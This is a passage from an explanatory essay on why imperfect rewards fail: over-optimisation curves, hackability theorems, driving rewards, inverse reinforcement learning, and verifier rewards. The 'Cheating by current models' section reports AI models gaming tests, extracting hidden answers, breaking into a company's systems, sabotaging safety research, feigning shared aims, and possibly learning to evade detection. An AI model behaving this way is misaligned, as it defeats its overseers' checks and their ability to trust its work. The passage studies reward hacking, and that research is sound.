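d = √( Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)) )

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The quantity under the root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same one that developers use as a penalty in RLHF. For best-of-n selection, in which the developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The best of 10 gives a distance of about 1.2, the best of 1,000 about 2.4 and the best of 60,000 about 3.2.

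Two curves fitted the gold reward well, where α and β are positive numbers that depend on the reward model:

- for best-of-n selection, R(d) = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α determines the early gain and β determines how quickly errors overtake it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1 in best-of-n selection, so the true reward is d(1 − 0.1d). The gain is 0.9 at d = 1, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, and falls to zero at d = 10. At d = 12, the system is 2.4 points worse than at the start. These coefficients are only illustrative, since reaching a distance of 5 by best-of-n selection would take about 200 billion answers per question. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger distances. On its curve, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

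Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also improved gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. When Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger one did not over-optimise more, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for both. This is weak evidence against the fear that more capable systems will automatically exploit a reward faster, because it rests on two small models. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could manipulate the reward deliberately, and warned that the curves may not hold for models that can.

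The experiment also leaves out human judges' errors, because it used the gold model's scores as the ground truth. A reward model trained on people's choices reproduces their mistakes and adds errors of its own.

Some developers now train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation still occurs with these methods, and that the reinforcement-learning curve fits them too, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold reward. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

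### When a proxy cannot be hacked

The curves describe particular reward models, and the curve for a better model might have no such peak. Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy can be unhackable, meaning that no change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, switching from one set of rooms to another can never raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. Leaving things out of a reward can be harmless, but only if what is left out never outweighs what remains.

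That example allows only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Most learning systems choose actions with probabilities that training can adjust by any small amount. For such systems, Skalse and colleagues prove a much more restrictive result. They consider any set of policies that includes at least one policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment of its probabilities. If a proxy and a true reward are unhackable on this set, either they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Any useful proxy that ranks the policies in such a set differently from the true reward is therefore hackable.

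The proof relies on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum:

1. Count how often, on average, a policy takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight if the task discounts the future. The expected return is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state.
2. If two rewards rank policies differently, their weights differ in a way that matters, so some small change in the visit counts raises one total and lowers the other.
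3. When the policy can change slightly in every direction, so can the visit counts. The system can therefore make the harmful change.

Suppose an office assistant chooses at random each hour between research, filing and doing nothing. An hour of research is worth 2 to its employer and an hour of filing is worth 1, but the proxy gives 1 for an hour of either. Over a ten-hour day, an assistant that does research half the time and nothing the other half scores 10 on the true reward and 5 on the proxy. One that files 80 per cent of the time and does nothing otherwise scores 8 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy by 3 and lowers the true reward by 2.

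The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy. Filing all day earns 10 on both the proxy and the true reward, while doing research 90 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise earns 9 on the proxy and 18 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem still applies to the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score, and to the set of policies that are nearly but not completely deterministic.

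The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment. If the office assistant must do the same thing every hour, it has three choices, worth 20, 10 and 0 to the employer and 10, 10 and 0 on the proxy. The proxy scores research and filing equally but never reverses the employer's ranking. Skalse and colleagues show that a useful proxy of this kind exists for any true reward on a finite set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in that result, which holds only if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one straight line. Some infinite sets also allow safe proxies, provided they contain no policy that the system can adjust freely in every direction.

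These exceptions give a developer limited help. The result for finite sets guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but the proof starts from the true reward, which the developer lacks. A guarantee can also cover very few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves one for only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. This usefully ensures that the system ends up no worse than the reference, but it does not rank the policies in between.

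The theorem is, however, a weak reason to expect disaster. It counts a proxy as hackable if a single harmful change exists, however small the harm and however unlikely training is to find that change. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. A dishwashing robot's reward is technically hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but the robot's failure to find that policy is not a practical concern. The theorem shows that safety has to come from limits on the policies or the optimisation, not from the proxy alone.

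Even with a perfect reward, a system that plans ahead can rank a worse plan above a better one because of errors in its model of how the world responds to its actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the system can choose from a large set of policies. Even when the set is finite, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward do not guarantee a safe imperfect world model. Limiting how many steps ahead the system plans can bound the loss.

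### Rewards that prefer a crash to a parked car

The errors in these examples are deliberate, so the examples don't show how good a reward an expert would write. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. Driving is a narrow task compared with general intellectual work, and most adults can recognise bad driving.

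The first test compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its journey and then crashes. Of the nine reward functions with enough published or privately supplied detail to test, seven gave the car that crashed a higher total reward, because the reward for progress outweighed the penalty for the collision.

A second test calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked had a higher expected return than driving. Suppose a successful trip earns 100, a crash halfway earns −50 and staying parked earns 0. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when one trip in three succeeds, since 100/3 − 50 × 2/3 = 0. For a 10 km journey, that is about one crash every 10 km. Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the nine published rewards and compared the results with American accident figures. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving was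 still the better choice for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.

One defence of these rewards is that a heavy penalty for crashing can teach an untrained car never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this but recommend starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. A fixed reward that suits an untrained car becomes dangerous once training works.

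In at least 13 of the 19 publications, the car also earned reward for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A reward for staying in its lane gives the car an incentive not to swerve round a pedestrian. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe the general mistake in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*: a reward often mixes what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. If a system is meant to surpass people, those beliefs are the part of its reward most likely to be out of date.

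The survey shows that experts can publish a reward with an obvious flaw without noticing it, because they judge the trained car by other measures. It covers research prototypes, so it is not evidence about cars on the road. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from the manual checks of Knox and colleagues, and called some of those checks impractical for complex traffic.

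### Cheating by current models

Language models now provide evidence from much more capable systems. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The result depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy.

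| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. This is close to the deliberate manipulation that Gao and colleagues, writing in 2022, thought their models were too weak to attempt.

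METR was testing a finished model, so we can't tell from its figures which rewards led the model to cheat. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often the model cheats. But a training run that scored answers the same way would have rewarded these submissions unless something else caught them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so such behaviour can have effects outside the test.

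In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to hack its reward. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained language models on some of its own programming tasks, which had loopholes. Models that found the loopholes also behaved badly in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from one narrow fault to many others emergent misalignment.

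Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with publicly available models and got a weaker result. Their models consistently learned to hack but only sometimes became misaligned. Among the runs whose prompt described the loopholes, the four most misaligned had overall rates of misaligned behaviour between 4 and 6.4 per cent. Some other runs scored much higher on one test, in which a model could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules.

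Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect when they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. Misalignment rose as the model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. When they told the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable, it still hacked, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as a model that had never hacked.

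That remedy stops the damage from spreading but doesn't repair the reward. It also suggests that the spread depends on what the hack implies about the model's role, which is closer to goal misgeneralisation than to an error in the reward. Jose and Stastny then tried to instil the same attitude in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described hacking as a helpful way to find faults. When questioned, the model endorsed this view, which would have led a developer who relied on its answers to expect less misalignment. But after learning to hack, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents.

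All three experiments used tasks with known loopholes, and in most cases the researchers described the loopholes to the model. The experiments therefore provide evidence about the effects of reward hacking, but little evidence about how often it arises in ordinary training.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner disputes a common account of how reward-trained systems fail. He argues that the usual training methods won't mainly produce reward optimisers, which he defines as agents that reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. A reward optimiser trained with rewards for eating pizza, for example, would take the reward and skip the pizza. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and the agent need not represent reward at all. He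 limits the claim to methods that adjust a policy directly, such as those common in language-model training.

Others dispute even this. *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes will earn reward. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grading program favoured code written in style A and the company's leadership favoured style B. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy used style A 80 per cent of the time and the second used it 30 per cent, the 50-point gap would measure how much more the model followed the grader's preference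 than the leadership's.

The researchers applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, while the model's preferences between other authorities changed much less. In one test, whether a version from late in training kept a promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The test cannot distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pursues it for some other purpose, but the results count against the idea that reward only instils habits.

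Turner's objection barely weakens the fourth premise, even if it is correct. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about reward. The reward still fails in that case, because training has strengthened a habit that scores well without solving the problem. The dispute matters more for predicting what the model will do in new situations. A habit of skipping tests may stay within programming, while a model that works out what its grader rewards could exploit the grader in any domain. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests that training on harmless-looking shortcuts can teach this more general strategy.

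### Stopping in time

A more damaging objection is that developers can stop optimising before the reward fails. On the best-of-n curve, the gain peaks at α²/4β, at a distance of α/2β, and a developer who stops there keeps all of it. In the example where the gain peaked at 2.5, a better reward model that halved β would double the peak to 5, at a distance of 10. A nearly right reward therefore allows a limited improvement, and a more accurate one allows more. The curves give no reason to expect the limit to be at human level.

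However, the developer has to know when to stop optimising. The proxy score doesn't show this, because it keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall. Gao and colleagues could see where the true reward peaked because they had the gold model. For work that nobody can judge reliably, the developer would have to guess, or stop early and give up part of the gain.

Penalties for moving away from the starting model have the same weakness. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the true reward at any given distance from the starting model, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings. Golechha and colleagues trained four models with no penalty and with two strengths of penalty, and every model learned to hack under most settings. A strong enough penalty would presumably prevent hacking, but it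 would also keep brilliant answers about as rare as they are in the starting model.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on new human judgements as the model changes. For the reinforcement-learning curve, Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the true reward. With β = 0.1, d = 5 and k = 4, the gain is about 0.7. The estimate assumes that the judges assess later answers as accurately as earlier ones, which is reasonable until the answers become too hard for them to judge.

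These measures refute the fourth premise if it means that every imperfect reward fails before it is useful. They don't refute the narrower claim that a fixed imperfect reward can usefully be optimised only up to a limit, and that finding that limit requires an independent check on the results. No one knows whether the limit for open-ended work is above or below the level of the best people.

### The incentive to fix hacking

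Developers also have a commercial reason to repair their rewards. A programming assistant that rewrites tests to pass them is little use to customers, so a company that wants a more capable model has to remove such loopholes. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving research. They suggest that the designers had probably noticed any that arose and adjusted the reward, since all eight teams that described their process had used trial and error.

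This objection is strong where failures are easy to see. It also fits the record so far, because language models have become much more capable despite years of imperfect rewards. But GPT-5.6 Sol, among the most capable models of its time, was also the one METR caught cheating most often, so developers can evidently make progress without eliminating hacking first.

Trial and error works less well against failures that look like success. Knox and colleagues point out that a subtle loophole can limit performance without causing obviously bad behaviour. If a customer cannot distinguish a sound research plan from a persuasive one, the company earns the same from both and has less reason to find the fault. Training against failures that people detect can also favour the ones they miss. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and said it could become more worried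 if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

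## Inferring the goal behind human behaviour

People often pursue goals they could not write down accurately. A driver who slows down near a school is trading speed against safety, but she could not say how many seconds a given risk is worth. A developer could treat her driving as evidence of what she is trying to achieve and train a system to achieve it better than she does. If this worked for intellectual tasks in general, developers could infer from human data the reward that, according to the third premise, nobody has.

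### From behaviour to a reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that maximises it, while inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, published by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, presents three methods for finding such a reward. A developer can then use ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new system on the inferred reward.

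Imitation training copies a person's choices without inferring the reward behind them, which matters when circumstances change. A system that has copied a commuter's turns will follow them into a closed road, while one that has inferred that she wants to reach her office quickly can look for another route. It can also score routes she has never taken, which it must do to find one better than her usual route.

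In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng consider tasks such as driving, where it is hard to say exactly how to trade one aim against another. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from other cars. Their algorithm looks for a policy with about the same average feature totals as the expert. If the totals match, the policy earns the same return as the expert whatever the true weights are, so the algorithm doesn't need to find them. But this only guarantees that the policy performs about as well as the expert.

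Many later methods have a similar limit. They look for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is close to the best possible, so a system trained on that reward has little room to improve on the demonstrator. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, call this a critical flaw. They instead look for a reward that explains why some attempts are better than others.

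### Learning from ranked attempts

Their method, T-REX, starts with a handful of recorded attempts ranked from worst to best. A network gives each state s a reward r(s), and R(i) is the sum of these rewards over attempt i. Brown and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry rule, familiar from RLHF, to these totals, which gives the loss

L = −Σ log [ e^R(j) / (e^R(i) + e^R(j)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs in which j ranks above i. T-REX needs no further judgements once its own training has begun. To get enough data from a few attempts, Brown and colleagues mostly trained the network on thousands of pairs of short excerpts.

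The resulting reward can score new behaviour higher than the best attempt. For example, if the better attempts at a running task go farther, the network may learn to reward speed, and it will then give a higher score to a run faster than any in its training data.

Brown and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots and eight Atari games. They ranked demonstrations from partly trained agents by their true scores. For each game, they trained the network on 12 demonstrations with the score and remaining lives hidden. The T-REX figures below are averages over 30 trials for the best of three training runs.

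| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX scored higher than the best demonstration in seven games, and more than twice as high in four of them. A method that imitated the demonstrations did worse than the average demonstration in every game. But the demonstrations were poor. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, the best Seaquest demonstration scored 101,120, far above T-REX's best score.

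Extrapolation failed in several ways. In Hero, where the player navigates a maze while pursuing several objectives, the agent scored zero. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games with no clear winner, although the agent still did slightly better than its demonstrations. A four-legged robot called Ant travelled 7 units, compared with 55 in its best demonstration, because the learned reward only loosely correlated with the true one. The very high score in Q*bert is weak evidence for the method, because the learned reward extrapolated badly and the agent happened to find a repeatable trick for luring an enemy off the edge.

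With demonstrations by human novices, T-REX beat the best of them in three of five games. It scored about 20,000 against 4,210 in Video Pinball, but zero against 2,600 in Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game. In a separate test, paid workers ranked the agents' demonstrations by watching videos. Their majority vote matched the true ranking on only 59 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games.

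The ranking does not have to come from a judge. Brown and colleagues also ranked the robots' demonstrations by when the learner had produced them, assuming that later attempts were better, and the results were mostly comparable. T-REX goes further than the chess models, whose transcendence came from removing scattered errors, because it extrapolates a direction of improvement. A person or some other source still has to supply that direction.

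### Many goals for the same behaviour

A single unranked record of behaviour leaves the goal much less certain. A policy is optimal for a reward if, in every state, its action leads on average to at least as much reward as any other action. Fischer (2012) notes that every policy meets this condition when the reward is zero everywhere, or any other constant. The careful driver's behaviour is therefore consistent with her not caring about anything. Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards under which a single departure from the observed policy would greatly reduce the expected reward. In T-REX, one pair of unequally ranked attempts is enough to rule out a constant reward.

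If the demonstrator is always rational, watching her in enough different environments can settle most of the remaining ambiguity. People make mistakes, though, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this creates a deeper problem. They describe a person as a reward R together with a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including every bias and blunder. The person's policy is π = p(R). Their argument goes as follows:

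1. Suppose an observer knows π completely, so that no further watching can add anything.
2. Choose any reward at all. Some planner turns that reward into π, since a planner could simply produce π whatever the reward. The behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.
3. For any planner p, define the opposite planner −p as the one that treats each reward as p would treat its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. A grandmaster who wants to win and plans perfectly makes exactly the same moves as one who wants to lose and gets every decision wrong.
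4. Try to choose between the explanations by preferring the simplest, measured by Kolmogorov complexity. The reversed pair costs only two minus signs, so it's about as simple as the original.
5. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest of all. One is that the person wants nothing and follows π by habit. Another is that the person's only goal is to do exactly what π prescribes. Each takes a description of π and adds a few words, and every explanation must contain enough information to produce π.

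The possible harm is large because, whatever policy a machine adopts, some reward consistent with the person's behaviour makes the machine's loss at least half the greatest loss possible.

Critics reply that the same argument would count against preferring simple theories in physics, where that preference works well. Someone could describe the whole history of the universe as initial conditions that already contain every event, plus laws that do nothing. The sensible explanation of a person might also be the simplest, if brains work by having goals and planning how to reach them. Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal arguments that it is not the simplest. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and a full account of a person's planner would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

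That reply is reasonable for the habit explanation but barely addresses the reversed pair. A physicist who only wants predictions can safely use a theory with two cancelling minus signs, but a machine that pursues the reversed reward does the opposite of what the person wants. Its predictions still match her behaviour, so checking them doesn't reveal the error.

### What has to be assumed about human error

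Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring goals from behaviour. People routinely work out each other's goals and largely agree, so they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. The practical question is how accurate a machine's version of those assumptions must be.

Methods for inferring goals usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better actions more often but sometimes slip at random. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Random slips do not explain this well, because people consistently underestimate how long work will take. It would be worse to wrongly attribute the behaviour to a taste for short-term pleasure,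 because a machine might then infer that the student enjoys writing late at night and delete the draft so that she could write it again.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data. In small grid worlds, they simulated demonstrators, some of which were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. To avoid the reversed explanation, they assumed either that the demonstrator was close to optimal or that the reward was already known for some tasks. They also assumed that the demonstrator planned in the same way on similar tasks. Learning the biases could work better than relying on a wrong assumption, but it required a neural network that planned inaccurately, and the harm from this outweighed the benefit of learning.

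Theory gives some support to the hope that a roughly correct model of human error is enough to infer a person's goal. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Without those assumptions, a tiny but adversarially chosen bias in the human model can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

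A machine can also infer the wrong goal if it is mistaken about the options a person had. Suppose a shopper buys peanuts because the shop has nothing else she can eat. A machine that thinks she could have chosen anything in the shop will conclude that peanuts are her favourite. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that in the most extreme case, the machine mistakes the person's choice for the worst one available, and its estimate shifts strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. Other mistakes about the options do much less damage, so a designer may be able to favour the less harmful kind.

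Researchers can measure all this in simulations because they choose the simulated person's reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) explains that researchers don't know real people's true rewards and would have to infer them using the same assumptions they want to test.

Assumptions about how well people pursue their goals are harder to get right when the system is meant to surpass them. If the developer assumes that people are nearly optimal, the inferred reward will include their shared mistakes as part of the goal. Allowing for large mistakes gives the system more room to improve on people, but it also makes their behaviour weaker evidence of what they want. Near-optimality is most plausible for tasks such as walking to a shop, where people have little room to improve.

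### A written reward as evidence

A developer can apply the same reasoning to a written reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted, given the situations she had in mind. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass where it can. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so her reward does not mention lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into lava.

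Their method assumes that Alice tends to choose a written reward that produces good behaviour in the world she is designing for:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β · V)

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in that world, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities given evidence, to work out which true rewards she might have had in mind.

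Since Alice's world contains no lava, her written reward is equally good evidence for a true reward that ignores lava, penalises it or favours it. Suppose the robot thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and going round it reduces the robot's reward by 2. Lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises average reward will still drive through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning, which gives more weight to the bad possibilities, so the robot goes round. In their grid-world tests, this method did substantially better than taking the reward literally, even when the designer had built no detector for lava.

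The method partially answers the fourth premise, because it helps a system identify where its proxy reward is untrustworthy. It is less useful for finding results better than any person's, since these often arise in situations the designer did not consider. A cautious system would avoid a strange but brilliant research strategy as it avoids lava, because the designer had considered neither. It could ask the designer instead, but she would then have to judge the strategy.

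### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning, taken literally, can give a machine the wrong kind of goal. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without acquiring the goal of getting coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the machine shares the person's reward, but only she knows what it is, so the machine has to learn about it from her actions. She can also teach it deliberately, for example by making coffee slowly so that it sees where she keeps the filters. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would misread this as inefficiency or a preference for making coffee slowly.

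A machine that is unsure whether a plan is good for a person has a reason to let her overrule it. Suppose it estimates that the plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the machine lets her decide and she always judges correctly, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she blocks the plan whenever it is bad.

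If she judges correctly only with probability q, letting her decide is worth 10q − 4. This is less than 2 when q is below 0.6, and a machine that knew this would do better to ignore her. If she cannot understand the plan, q may be close to 0.5. The machine also has to estimate q, which requires an assumption about human error that it cannot infer from behaviour alone. Assistance games therefore describe a better relationship between person and machine, but they do not solve the identification problem.

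### Inferred rewards for language models

Recent applications to language models focus on tasks where developers have expert answers but no program to check new ones. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains two roles against each other. One writes out its reasoning and answers a question, earning reward when its answer looks like an expert's. The other, the critic, tries to tell the two answers apart. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), the only reward is the probability a judge assigns to an answer being the reference answer. The model never sees examples of expert reasoning during this training, so it can develop its own.

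*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers a reward for the reasoning itself, using worked solutions to school mathematics, medical and general knowledge questions. Training on this reward beat direct imitation of the solutions in most settings tested. Using the reward to choose among several answers raised the share of correct first choices by up to 17.4 percentage points, and it located reasoning mistakes with up to 86.1 per cent accuracy.

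These methods offer a way to train on expert work without a verifier, but the reward for resembling an expert is highest at expert level. Suppose experts give answer y with probability E(y) and the model gives it with probability π(y). If the critic sees equal numbers of answers from each, a perfect critic would put the probability that y came from an expert at

E(y) / (E(y) + π(y))

If experts give an answer 30 per cent of the time and the model gives it 10 per cent of the time, the critic's estimate is 0.75, and training makes the answer more common. Once the model gives every answer as often as the experts do, the estimate is always one half and the model has nothing more to learn from the critic. An answer that no expert would give gets zero, even if it is better than all of theirs. Real critics are imperfect and may reward some better answers, but the training target is only to match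 the experts. *rePIRL* (2026), which infers a reward for each step of a model's reasoning, likewise describes the aim of inverse reinforcement learning as a policy as good as the expert's.

Inferring a goal may differ even less from imitation. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, fine-tuning a language model on expert answers is mathematically equivalent to one form of inverse reinforcement learning. The paper also recovers a reward for each word from the fine-tuned model. This reward may make further training more efficient, but it comes from the same unranked expert answers, so it adds no information about which answers would improve on them.

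### Goals that nobody has pursued

A learned reward can sometimes recognise success that nobody has demonstrated. Brown and colleagues searched for the Space Invaders screen that their learned reward scored highest, and found one with every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved. Other methods generalise less well. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a standard method four demonstrations of moving to the centre of a flat area. The reward it learned was high only near the demonstrated paths and gave no useful guidance elsewhere. Their own method, which scored each candidate reward by how well a system trained on it matched the expert, produced a reward that rose towards the centre from all sides. Both experiments tested a goal that the demonstrations already pursued, either in a new situation or to a greater degree of success.

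A developer might try to extrapolate intellectual progress in the same way, by ranking scientific papers from different decades and assuming that later work is better. The network might learn to reward accurate predictions and careful controls, but it might also learn to reward length, long author lists and the use of currently fashionable statistics, all of which have increased as knowledge has grown. Either set of features would explain the ranking of existing papers about equally well, and the two would produce different rankings only for papers unlike any yet written.

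If no person has held or understood a goal, there is no behaviour to infer it from. Nobody could have inferred the aims of modern algebra by watching Bronze Age merchants do their accounts. At best, an observer might have identified a more general aim, such as curiosity, and guessed what it would lead to. That guess would have required assumptions about how people's aims change as they learn, which the merchants' behaviour could not have confirmed.

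General capability may not require new goals, since it concerns tasks that people already take on. Medicine, for example, has a recognisable aim, and a machine that inferred it could treat existing therapies as imperfect attempts to achieve it. The machine would still need a way to judge which results come closer to that aim. Doctors' behaviour is good evidence that they want their patients to live longer, but it is little evidence of which of two untried drugs would help more.

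## Automatically checked answers as the reward

For some tasks nobody has to infer a goal or give an opinion, because a program can check the result. Researchers call such a program a verifier. It may be a proof checker, or a set of tests that runs a piece of code and compares the output with what the code should produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the reward as

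r = V(x, y)

where x is the question, y is the model's answer and V is the verifier, which returns 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise.

A verifier can reward results above human level because, like a human judge, it may be able to check a result that it could not find. For example, a program that can only multiply could correctly reward the first system to factor a number that nobody had factored before.

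Many verifiers can only check answers to problems that someone has already solved. In training on school and competition mathematics, for example, the program often just compares the model's final answer with a stored one. The model may learn methods from these problems that help it with harder ones, but this kind of verifier cannot reward the model for solving an open problem. A proof checker can, because it needs only a statement and a proposed proof.

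### Scoring answers against each other

A reward of 1 means more on a question that the model usually gets wrong. Group relative policy optimisation, a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, takes this into account. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a score relative to the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the words of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to the scores. If only one answer is correct, it scores +2.65. Most versions also cap how much a single update can change the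 probability of a word, typically at about 20 per cent.

If none of the eight answers is correct, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The imitation-trained model must therefore succeed sometimes before training on the verifier can help. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, only about one in 125 groups of eight will contain a correct answer.

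The whole answer also gets a single score, so a muddled argument that happens to end on the right number gets the same reward as a sound one.

### AlphaProof's hundred million proofs

A formal proof language closes that loophole by checking every step. In Lean, the most widely used one for this work, a proof is a piece of code, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if each step follows from what came before. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof to write such proofs:

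1. A network with 3 billion parameters learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. The network then imitated about 300,000 individual steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. A language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, using a tree search like AlphaZero's, and trained on the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted.

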